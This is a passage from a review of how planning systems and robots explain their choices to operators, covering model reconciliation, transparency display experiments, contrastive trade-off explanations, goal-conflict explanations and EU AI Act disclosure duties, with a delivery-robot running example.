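A full context record for a large building would be long, and the operator would already know most of it. Model reconciliation selects the entries that explain the operator's surprise. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define it for planners. A "model" in their sense contains the starting state, the goals, and the actions available, with their requirements, effects and costs. The method compares the planner's model with the user's picture of it:

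1. The planner finds the best plan in its own model.
2. It checks whether this plan is also the best one in the user's model. If so, there is nothing to explain.
3. If not, it lists the differences between the two models.
4. It tries out corrections to the user's model, looking for the smallest set that makes its plan the best one there too.
5. It shows the user those corrections.

Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) the lowest cost of any plan in *M*. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections that turns the user's model into a model *M*′ where *C*(π, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′).

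Suppose the operator's model differs from the robot's in four ways. The operator doesn't know that the east corridor closed this morning, so they expect the robot to take route E along it. Route E would take 5 minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions and one private room. With the same weights as before, its weighted total is 8, lower than route A's 13, so the operator can't see why the robot would choose A. The operator also believes that the corridor on route B is empty, which would reduce B's total from 15 to 12. Finally, the operator doesn't know that the robot's charging station has moved or that a storeroom on the top floor is now an office.

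| Corrections to the operator's model | Cost of E | Cost of B | Cost of A | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 13 | E |
| East corridor is closed | Impossible | 12 | 13 | B |
| Route B has obstacles | 8 | 15 | 13 | E |
| Both | Impossible | 15 | 13 | A |

The smallest explanation is "The east corridor is closed, and there are obstacles on route B." Mentioning only the closed corridor would leave the operator wondering why the robot didn't take route B. The charging station and the new office don't affect the choice.

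A program could list all four differences, but the operator would have to work out which ones matter. It could instead list only the differences that concern the proposed route. Here that list would be empty, because the operator has no false beliefs about route A.

The smallest explanation may fail once the operator learns more. Suppose the operator believes a locked door blocks a short cut through the loading bay, but the door is actually open and the floor is flooded. The smallest explanation of route A leaves out both facts. If the operator later learns the door is open, route A will look like a mistake again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that no later correction can undo. In this case, it would include the flood.

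Corrections can also concern the robot's abilities. The paper's example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this will think the tucking is a waste of time. The explanation is the single correction that moving requires a tucked arm.

The search for the smallest set can be slow, because every candidate set creates a new planning problem, and each extra difference doubles the number of sets. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, timed a related search on six problems. It took between 1 and 45 seconds with two differences between the models, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes with ten.

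Their program can also choose a plan that needs less explanation. In one demonstration, a robot explores a collapsed building while its commander works from an old map. The robot can use a newly opened passage, which requires three corrections to the commander's map, or clear the rubble from a familiar one, which requires one correction. The program minimises the number of corrections plus α times the extra cost of the plan, where the designer sets α. In their user study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that already looked best on the user's map needed no corrections but cost 16. That is a large increase in plan cost to save two or three short sentences, and it leaves the user's map uncorrected.

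### Do people find the corrections useful?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports that people give explanations of this kind themselves. The researchers gave 22 students a correct map, a plan, and a teammate's faulty map, and asked them to mark corrections on the faulty map that would convince the teammate that the plan was the best. Each student explained 12 plans. The 12 students who got no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers asked the other ten to use as little information as possible, and these students mostly found the smallest sufficient set of corrections. The students were more confident that their corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments.

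In the study by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 27 people played the commander. They saw a map that might be out of date and a robot's plan, and had to decide whether the plan was the best possible. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. On the 40 occasions when the plan was the best one on the participant's own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time, though by the theory they didn't need one. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners. The results don't cover whether the explanations made participants' answers more accurate.

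### When the system's model is wrong

Model reconciliation depends on a good estimate of the user's model. The 2017 method assumes that this model is available in the same format as the robot's, and that the user can use it to find the best plan as reliably as the planner can. If the program wrongly assumes that the operator knows about the closed corridor, its explanation will leave out the one fact the operator needed.

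*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption of a known user model unrealistic for robots that assist people, since users would have to spell out everything they believe. Its robot instead uses a language model to predict how the user's beliefs differ from its own model, based on the user's question and the robot's data. This removes the need for a written model of the user, but the prediction can still be wrong. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids such predictions by letting users add constraints to the planner's model and see the resulting plan. Users may conclude that their own plan was better.

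A more serious problem is that the 2017 method takes all its corrections from the system's model, so it treats every difference between that model and the user's as the user's mistake. Suppose the east corridor reopened an hour ago but the robot's map still shows it as closed. The method will then produce a short, clear but false explanation of an unnecessary detour. In the flight-planning case, it could have treated a pilot's well-founded doubts about the forecast as errors to correct.

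Chakraborti and colleagues answer that users don't have to accept the corrections and can instead argue for a change to the robot's model. The explanation makes this easier because it lets an operator who has just walked down the east corridor see that the robot's map is wrong, which "Route A" alone would not have revealed. But this works only for facts the operator can check, and a commander outside a collapsed building can't check much. Each correction should therefore come with its source and age, for example "East corridor closed (building manager's notice, 7:40 today)".

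In recent work, the person and the robot can correct each other. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither is likely to start with a complete model. They fill gaps in each other's models through conversation, with a language model translating between ordinary language and the robot's planning language. An experiment proposed in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would measure how close both models come to the truth after several exchanges, though it covers only models that are incomplete but otherwise correct. A model that contains an error, such as a map that shows an open corridor as closed, is harder to correct because someone has to decide whether to believe the person or the robot.

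### What EU law will require

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) will require some of this information by law. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply clear instructions for use, which have to state:

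- the system's intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people, and what input data it needs
- where applicable, what it can provide to help explain its output, and how deployers should interpret that output
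- the measures for human oversight, and the maintenance the system needs

The instructions must also cover planned changes to the system, the computing resources it needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.

If Article 13 applied to the flight planner, its provider would presumably have to disclose that the program treats forecasts as certain, since this is a known circumstance that affects its accuracy. But the provider writes the instructions in advance, so an operator can't learn from them that today's obstacle reading is 12 days old. The system has to supply that information while it is running, and Article 13 doesn't specify a context record for each output.

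The list doesn't explicitly include the weights in the objective function either. Annex IV of the Act does require providers to document what the system is designed to optimise and how much its different parameters matter. But that documentation is for the authorities, and the Act doesn't require providers to give it to deployers.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and a year later for regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

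## Deciding what the operator sees

A system with written goals, weights and a context record holds more than an operator can read before every trip, so somebody has to choose what goes on the screen. Much of the research on that choice uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and the model has a level of information to support each.

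| Level | What it covers | The delivery robot's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, plans and actions | Taking printer paper to the far end of the building by route A. Now in the post room, battery at 60%. |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | A scores 13, B scores 15 (lower is better), at 1 per minute, 5 per collision and 2 per private room. Server room off limits. Last obstacle reading: 12 days ago. |
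| 3 | Predicted outcome and its uncertainty | Arrival in 9 to 13 minutes, most likely 10. One collision every five trips on average. One private room. |

The range in the bottom row is worth including. If the trip took 13 minutes, route A would score 16 and rank below B, but an operator who saw only "10 minutes" would have no reason to suspect this.

The goal, "Deliver the paper", belongs to level 1, and the weights that express priorities belong to level 2. Chen and colleagues don't think operators always need all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough. An operator who sees only those can tell that 10 minutes is too slow for a blood sample, but not that the system rejected a faster route because it crosses two more private rooms.

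*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) presents a revised model in which information flows both ways. Suppose a planner displays the three constraints it works within, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them doesn't matter. The operator can then tell the planner to ignore it. Without the display, the operator might never learn that the plan was worse than it needed to be. The best argument for showing a system's reasoning is that the operator often knows something the system doesn't.

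### What the experiments tested

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for soldiers. It balances aims such as finishing the mission and keeping enough resources for later, and an icon shows the top "motivator" behind its current action, such as time. In a 2017 experiment, participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot, using four versions of its display. The simplest showed the robot's state, surroundings and goal. The second added the motivator, the third added predictions such as the time to its destination, and the fourth added the uncertainty of the information.

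When participants had the predictions as well as the motivator, they understood the robot's reasons better, anticipated its future state better and trusted it more. The effects on understanding were small, with the display accounting for roughly 6 or 7% of the variation. Uncertainty information brought no further benefit, and workload didn't differ between displays.

The 2018 paper reports no gain from adding the motivator icon alone, which is the part of this experiment that concerns priorities. However, the paper describes the simplest display as already including "the current highest influence on its reasoning", so participants may have had much of the same information without the icon.

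In a study by Mercado and colleagues (2016), college students used IMPACT, a planner for teams of unmanned vehicles. They received two plans, one of them recommended by the planner, and had to follow or reject the recommendation. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that students who also saw the planner's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and sensor coverage, accepted correct recommendations 87% of the time, 11 points more than students who saw only the basic plan. Adding uncertainty information raised this only to 89%, but overall performance, which includes rejecting bad recommendations, was best when students saw all the information.

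In a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues (2016), students could see how much weight the planner gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. Every version of the display included these weights. The researchers varied only the predictions and the uncertainty, so the results can't be used to tell whether the weights helped. Students again did best with everything on display, but took longer to respond.

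*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that performance in the Squad Member and IMPACT experiments improved consistently as the agents became more transparent. The same laboratory's experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes to a person guiding a convoy, don't fit that pattern. Wright and colleagues (2016) compared a bare recommendation, one with a reason ("Dense fog ahead"), and one with a reason and the age of the report ("Dense fog ahead, 1 hour").

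When participants had no information about the alternative route, the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age eliminated these gains, though participants reported more trust than they did with the reason alone. When they had information about both routes, the reasons helped little and hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a transparent display should lower trust in an unreliable system, so higher trust doesn't show that a display works.

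In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. More information improved situation awareness without adding to workload, and the navigators understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. They took longer to work out its decisions when the display included its reasoning. The experiment doesn't separate the system's priorities from the rest of its reasoning. Navigators also already know the collision regulations, so they may have had less to learn about the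 system's aims than our robot's operator would.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. In two of them, crews performed better when they could see the workings of individual controllers, protections and other local automation. The other study displayed the activity of automation that carried out whole procedures on dedicated screens, and it did not reproduce the benefits. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to agents, which is a serious reservation because the SAT model is meant for agents. But the dedicated screens may have contributed as much to the failure as the kind of automation did. The studies also don't isolate the effect of showing goals, which the paper's definition of transparency includes alongside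 responsibilities, capabilities, activities and effects.

The closest thing to a test of a priority display is an online game in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022). In the game, 180 people had to shoot down missiles heading for cities and ignore the other 30%. A separate group of 30 used each of six displays. The table shows how much each group's scores changed from its unaided sessions, in which players had the display but no automatic aiming. "Threats hit" is the share of dangerous missiles that players shot down, "accuracy" is the share of their hits that were on dangerous missiles, and the combined score (F1) balances the two.

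| Display | Level | Threats hit | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Numbers ranking the targets | 1 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Squares, larger for more urgent targets | 2 | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Paths of the missiles | 2 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| The agent's planned sequence | 3 | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
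| Graph of the team's performance | 3 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Only one of the two level 1 displays improved performance, while both level 2 displays did, so the figures don't support the abstract's claim that level 1 displays led to better performance. The levels are also hard to tell apart. Daronnat and colleagues assign the numbers and the squares to different levels, although both show the agent's ranking of targets. Players were significantly more accurate with the numbers. Neither display shows how the agent ranks its aims, such as whether it puts saving shots above protecting cities.

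Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found that displays from the Army's own laboratory also differed in what they placed on each level. They judged it premature to call the model validated, which seems fair. The model is still a useful checklist of what an operator might need, but a designer shouldn't expect each added level to bring a predictable gain.

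### Showing the work itself

Ecological interface design starts from the work instead of the system. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it around 1990, building on Rasmussen's hierarchy of purposes and equipment. The designer identifies the limits on the work and what can be done within them, then draws those limits so that the operator can see whether a proposal fits.

Chen and colleagues describe a fuel display by Kilgore and Voshell. A grid of squares represents a vehicle's full tank, and coloured squares show how much fuel each plan will use. A red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel. If a new plan would take the fuel below that level, the squares below the line turn red. The operator can see that the plan is bad without knowing how the planner chose it.

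For the delivery robot, the designer could plot each route by its travel time and the number of private rooms it crosses, and shade the area beyond the deadline. If a blood sample has to arrive within 8 minutes, route A, which takes 10, falls in the shaded area, while route B, which takes 6, falls outside it. The operator can reject A immediately, whatever weights the robot gives to travel time and private rooms.

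This works even if the system's goal is wrong, or if nobody can state it, as with a policy learned from reward. It may also help with events the designers didn't foresee. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues evaluated it for that purpose with licensed nuclear operators in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008). Similarly, the airline pilots who sketched their own routes worked directly with the weather map and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

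An ecological display can't show which fault produced a bad route, though, so an operator who rejects route A still doesn't know whether to change the weights or correct the map. The plot may also use the same stale obstacle readings as the planner. And a deadline is easier to draw than a soft goal such as disturbing few people, which has no exact cutoff. If the deadline is 12 minutes, both routes are acceptable, and the operator needs the weights to see why the robot prefers A.

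Chen and colleagues see ecological design as compatible with their own approach. They cite a series of studies that, they say, consistently found it helped operators understand and predict what agents would do. None of the experiments described above compares the two approaches directly. A sensible screen for the robot would combine them, so that the operator could check the route on the plot and the priorities in one line of text beside it ("one private room counts as much as two minutes").

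### Always visible, on request or hidden

Designers sometimes hide automation on purpose. Electronic stability control in a car corrects a skid without showing the driver what it is doing, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to display its activity. They contrast it with MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' transition training. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots tried to counteract a system whose aim and activity they couldn't see.

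These cases differ in whether the person may have to step in. A driver cannot usefully help during a skid correction, but the pilots had to counteract the software themselves.

Showing information on request saves space, but people have to suspect a problem before they ask, and some of the airline pilots never looked at the wind display. For the robot, it would be reasonable to always show the goal, the predicted arrival time, any unusual constraint and any weight that somebody has changed since yesterday, and to show the full list of weights only when the operator presses a button.

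Some information doesn't need screen space because the operator can learn it beforehand. The 2025 experiment *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that instructions about simple features of an algorithm substantially improved the joint performance of people and automation, but confidence ratings for each decision did not, even though the ratings were valid. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) likewise found no gain in accuracy from labels such as "somewhat confident" and "highly confident". Such labels give the operator nothing to check, unlike a specific statement such as "Nobody has measured the obstacles on route B for 12 days".

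### How much detail, and in what form

The RoboLeader result complicates the advice to show the age of every fact. Its researchers suspect that participants didn't know what to make of "1 hour", since fog can clear or thicken in that time. A 2026 dissertation from Delft, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes disclosing information from clarifying it. In those terms, "1 hour" disclosed the report's age without clarifying what that age implied.

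According to Chen and colleagues, Rovira and colleagues found a better way to use the age of information. Their display combined age with other influences, such as the effect of weather on sensors, and coloured each piece of information green, yellow or red to show how reliable it was. When the task became demanding, performance dropped less among people who saw the colours than among people who didn't. The robot's display could colour the obstacle reading in the same way and show its date with one click.

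Compression also has limits. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that packs five kinds of evidence about trust and risk into panels, colours and positions. They warn that the icon has too many combinations to remember, and that two versions with different meanings can look almost identical.

Graphics often save time. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants who saw more information made correct decisions faster and reported less workload, whereas earlier studies had found slower decisions or no reduction in workload. The researchers think this is because they used icons and graphics, while most of the earlier displays used text. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed. In the missile game, however, participants were more accurate with plain numbers than with graphic squares.

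Uncertainty is the hardest thing to display. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges over single probabilities, graphics for comparing uncertainties, and training for people who have to interpret extreme values. They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take bigger risks when they seem to be choosing between losses. For a display meant to help people judge a plan, giving both chances seems safer ("98 trips in 100 arrive on time, 2 don't").

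### Before or after the operator forms a view

An operator who sees the recommended route first may look only for reasons to accept it. The airline pilots were ready to follow the computer's route around a storm, which suggests that the system should hold back its recommendation until the operator has studied the situation.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, a 2025 experiment by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, complicates that advice. Participants managed unmanned vehicles, and the researchers separately varied the extra information and the recommendation, which most studies combine. Participants seemed to scrutinise the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but they decided faster and more accurately with one. The extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

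The two results may differ because of what the systems left out. The flight planner ignored the uncertainty of the forecast, so pilots gained from thinking about the weather for themselves. If a system has all the important facts, holding back its recommendation makes operators slower and less accurate, but neither the designer nor the operator can be sure in advance that it has them. Neither study directly varied the order in which operators saw the context and the recommendation. The robot's display could briefly show the building, the deadline and any blocked corridors before adding the route, but somebody would have to test whether that helps.

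### What it costs, and what recent reviews conclude

Chen and colleagues expected operators' workload to rise with the amount of information. In most of these experiments it didn't, at least by participants' own ratings. More often, the extra information slowed people down, as it did the ship's navigators and the students in the follow-up IMPACT study. Workload did rise in some studies. The 2018 paper reports that Helldin and colleagues (2014) improved performance at a target-classification task by showing sensor accuracy and uncertainty, but decisions took longer and workload rose. Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which information about the automation overloaded nuclear operators and distracted them from their main work. A few extra seconds hardly matter when a robot is waiting in a post room, but van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care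 where time is critical.

Overall, the evidence favours showing operators more than a bare recommendation. The largest review is a meta-analysis of 89 experiments by Sargent and colleagues. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), it found benefits for errors, speed, trust and situation awareness, but also signs that people may rely too much on a transparent system when it is wrong. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) cites its researchers' earlier experiments, in which transparency improved accuracy by 0.43 standard deviations, an effect they class as small to medium. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls the experimental evidence "promising but incomplete", because effects vary between tasks and some displays make the work harder.

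Recent design proposals fit the display to the situation. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) suggests that people doing a familiar task can often infer what an agent intends from minimal cues. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes that software for remote operators of autonomous ships switch between showing an overview, reasons, uncertainties and alternatives as workload and risk change. A display that changes by itself could hide the priorities when the operator is busiest, so the goal and any broken constraint should probably stay visible in a fixed place.

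Language-model agents also create more to display, since one task can involve dozens of steps. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites research showing that more detail about these steps can make an agent's behaviour harder to understand, and that developers rarely watch coding agents work. They mostly review the results afterwards. Their display has to preserve the goal and assumptions the agent was using at each important decision, because both may have changed by the time they look.

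## Explaining a single output by its trade-offs and goal conflicts

An operator can read the delivery robot's weights and still wonder why it proposed route A when route B is four minutes faster. A contrastive explanation answers such a question by comparing the system's choice with a named alternative. In a user study in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, participants looked at problems from three small planning domains, and the vast majority of their questions had this contrastive form, "why this rather than that?"

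The alternative can come from the operator or from the program. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice to the program.

### Building the sentence

Their method has four steps:

1. The planner finds the plan with the lowest weighted total and calculates its result on each concern. For route A, the results are 10 minutes, 0.2 expected collisions and one private room.
2. For each concern in turn, the program looks for a non-dominated plan that does better on that concern by at least a set amount. If several plans qualify, it takes the one that costs least on the other concerns, at their usual weights.
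3. If no plan does better on a concern, the program tells the operator that the chosen plan already has the best possible result there.
4. For each alternative it has found, the program fills in a ready-made sentence with the gain, the loss, and a statement that the gain isn't worth the loss.

If A and B are the only routes, A already has the fewest collisions and private rooms, so the program finds one alternative, for travel time. The explanation reads:

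> I could arrive 4 minutes sooner by taking route B, but it would add 0.4 expected collisions and take me through two more private rooms. I decided against it because saving the time is not worth the extra collisions and intrusion.

"Not worth" means that the weighted gain is smaller than the weighted loss. With the weights used earlier (1 per minute, 5 per collision, 2 per room), the gain is 4 and the loss is 2 + 4 = 6. The robot's explanation leaves out the weights, so the operator learns only that four minutes count for less than 0.4 collisions and two rooms together. The robot would print the same sentence whether a minute counted 0.1 or 1.4, although at 1.4 it would be close to switching to B. Adding "4 against 6" would show how close the decision was.

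Step 2 can also find compromises that the planner would never choose. In the earlier example of the fast, quiet and middle routes, the planner never chooses the middle one, whatever the weights. But if the robot takes the quiet route and the program looks for a faster one, the program picks the middle route, which adds less disturbance than the fast one. An operator who thought no compromise existed would now see one.

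### Did the explanations help?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations in an experiment where participants judged whether a plan was the best at the prices they were given. They recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Of the remaining 99 participants, 49 received no explanations and 50 received explanations with one to three alternatives for each plan. Everyone answered three questions from a pool of 48, which paired each of 16 price lists with three scenarios.

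The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). For a typical participant, that works out roughly as follows:

| Correct answers | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's prices differed from the participant's | 44% | 75% |
| Robot's prices matched the participant's | 68% | 89% |

These percentages come from the statistical model's published coefficients, not raw counts. The log-odds of a correct answer start at 0.75, fall by 1.01 if the plan is mismatched (the prices differ), and rise by 1.34 with an explanation. For someone with an explanation and a mismatched plan, the log-odds are 0.75 − 1.01 + 1.34 = 1.08, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.08), or about 75%. The model assumes that explanations improve the odds equally for matched and mismatched plans, because the researchers found no significant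 difference in the effect.

According to the paper's discussion section, people with explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but 3.8 is an odds ratio. If it were a ratio of probabilities, 44% would become 167%. With explanations, people were about 1.7 times as likely to answer correctly for mismatched plans and 1.3 times as likely for matched ones.

That is still a large improvement, and it is largest where operators most need it. But by these estimates, people with explanations would approve about a quarter of the plans that didn't suit their prices. Explanations also raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

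The experiment also doesn't show which part of the explanation helped. Without an explanation, participants had to find a better route on the map themselves, whereas with one they had up to three candidate routes and could compare each gain and loss at their own prices. A plain table of these alternatives might have helped as much as the sentences did.

Participants were assigned their preferences as a fixed price list, so the study couldn't show whether the robot's explanations would change a user's own preferences. An operator without fixed prices might read "not worth the extra collisions" as advice and adopt the robot's priorities, and their approval would then be weak evidence that the plan suited them. The task was also small, with just three concerns and one map layout in which only the obstacles and types of area changed. The scenarios didn't include map errors, so the results don't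 show whether an explanation would help someone notice an outdated obstacle reading or make them less likely to look for one.

### Goals that cannot all be met

Explaining a trade-off requires weights on the goals, but an operator may have only a list of soft goals that the system can't meet in full. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A new approach to plan-space explanation*, propose answering "Why doesn't the plan meet this goal?" by naming the other goals that would become impossible if it did.

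To do this, the program first computes the goal conflicts. A goal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, but if the operator drops any one of them, some plan can meet the rest.

Suppose the robot has 20 minutes of battery left and four soft goals. Each delivery is a round trip from the post room.

- Deliver the mail (8 minutes).
- Deliver the blood sample (9 minutes).
- Deliver the printer paper (10 minutes through private offices, or 15 minutes around them).
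- Stay out of private rooms.

Any two of these goals fit into 20 minutes, but three combinations of three don't:

| Goal conflict | Minutes needed |
|---|---|
| Mail, blood sample, paper | 27 |
| Mail, paper, no private rooms | 23 |
| Blood sample, paper, no private rooms | 24 |

All four goals together are impossible too, but they don't count as a separate conflict because they contain smaller ones.

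Suppose the robot has a 17-minute plan to deliver the mail and the sample without entering a private room. The operator asks why it isn't delivering the paper. The answer combines all the conflicts that contain the paper: if the robot delivers it, it can meet only one of the other three goals. The operator can also ask for the "corrections", the smallest sets of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable. Here the operator can give up either the paper or any two of the other goals.

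The program needs no weights because the operator chooses between these corrections. This makes conflicts useful when people are still working out what they want. For example, someone who thought the paper was urgent may drop it after seeing it in every conflict.

However, the list doesn't distinguish near misses from conflicts that are harder to resolve. The mail and paper tasks take only three minutes too long when the robot avoids private rooms, so a slightly fuller battery would be enough. The mail, sample and paper tasks take seven minutes too long. The operator would need the overruns in the right-hand column of the table to know which limit is worth questioning, but a plain list of conflicts omits them. The conflicts also depend on the problem context, so if the robot's map overstates the detour around the offices by three minutes, the first of these conflicts doesn't exist.

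### User studies of conflict explanations

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a web tool in which people select goals, see a plan that meets them, ask why the plan doesn't meet another goal, and try again. In the paper's example, two trucks with limited fuel deliver five packages. The example has eleven goals, including "the same truck is used for package 0 and 2", and ten conflicts.

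They tried it on six planning researchers from their own group, who had to find a plan worth as many points as possible out of 14. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 attempts. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up after five attempts and the other two used all ten attempts allowed, averaging 8.5 points, or 7.3 if the person who gave up is included. The test can't show much about the method's benefits because it had only six participants, all colleagues who already knew the method, but their complaints were useful. Almost all of them began by selecting goals that couldn't all be achieved together, and the tool didn't yet let them ask why.

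*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), a later and much larger study, gave online participants up to 30 minutes for each of three tasks. Each task had 50 people who could ask questions and 50 who couldn't, and many people took part in more than one task. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high total. The planner and the explanations ignored these points. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, explains that experts would care about the result for its own sake, but test participants need an incentive.

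| Task | Goals | Conflicts | Did people with explanations score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a family's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Yes, throughout |
| Delivering packages by truck | 15 | 37 | Yes, from 15 minutes onwards |
| Collecting data with a Mars rover | 14 | 102 | No significant difference |

On average, participants who saw explanations did better in all three tasks, but in the rover task the group without explanations eventually caught up. The researchers suspected that people needed more experience with the tool for the rover task, so they looked separately at participants who had already done another task. The advantage was larger among these participants but still not statistically significant.

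The exclusion criteria may have inflated the results. The researchers excluded participants from both groups if they hadn't worked on the task properly, but also excluded anyone in the explanation group who asked no questions. People who ask questions may be more diligent, and the study had no way to select equally diligent people in the other group.

Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every task, including the one where the explanations made no significant difference to scores. A designer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the explanations worked equally well in every task.

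Some participants who couldn't ask questions described what they would have liked to know. About 16% of their answers concerned conflicts between goals, which supports the approach. Another 14% concerned the problem itself, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up, which a list of conflicts doesn't answer. If the real trucks can exchange packages but the planner's model doesn't allow it, some of the listed conflicts don't really exist.

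### Adding a language model

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people ask in their own words about conflicts. A language model (GPT-4.1-mini) turns each question into one of six standard types, an ordinary program answers it from the conflicts and corrections, and the language model words the reply. In the paper's small example, a parent who plans to take the children to a match asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The program finds that cooking requires dropping the match, and the language model replies that the parent would need to cancel it.

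They tested the system on a harder version of the family afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. For 15 minutes, 66 people used the language model while 65 chose standard questions from a menu and received standard answers.

| | Language model | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

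The difference in scores isn't significant. People with the language model asked half as many questions, but a single question could trigger several calculations. On average, their questions led to about 42 calculations. They also rated the interface as more helpful. Both groups had access to conflict explanations, so the study doesn't measure whether the explanations helped.

In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the menu group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that conversational explanations may build on one another. Motivation might also explain the correlation, if more motivated participants asked more questions and scored higher, but it wouldn't explain why the menu group showed no link.

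The language model adds a new source of error. It correctly classified 91 of the 100 questions the researchers checked. Most of the mistakes were unnecessary requests for clarification, or new questions that the system treated as follow-ups and answered without a fresh calculation. The second kind is more dangerous because the operator gets a fluent answer that may have no calculation behind it. The interface reduces the risk of misunderstanding by showing how it interpreted a question before it uses the conflicts to answer. The researchers didn't check whether the answers summarised the conflicts correctly, which is an important gap if operators will act on those answers.

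A correct answer can still mislead. In the framework, "Can the robot deliver the paper?" means "Can it do so without giving up anything it already achieves?" In the battery example, the standard answer would therefore be "It is not possible", although the robot can deliver the paper if the operator gives up two other goals. The operator would get the useful answer by asking "How can the robot deliver the paper?" A safer reply to the first question would be "Only if you give up two of these three goals."

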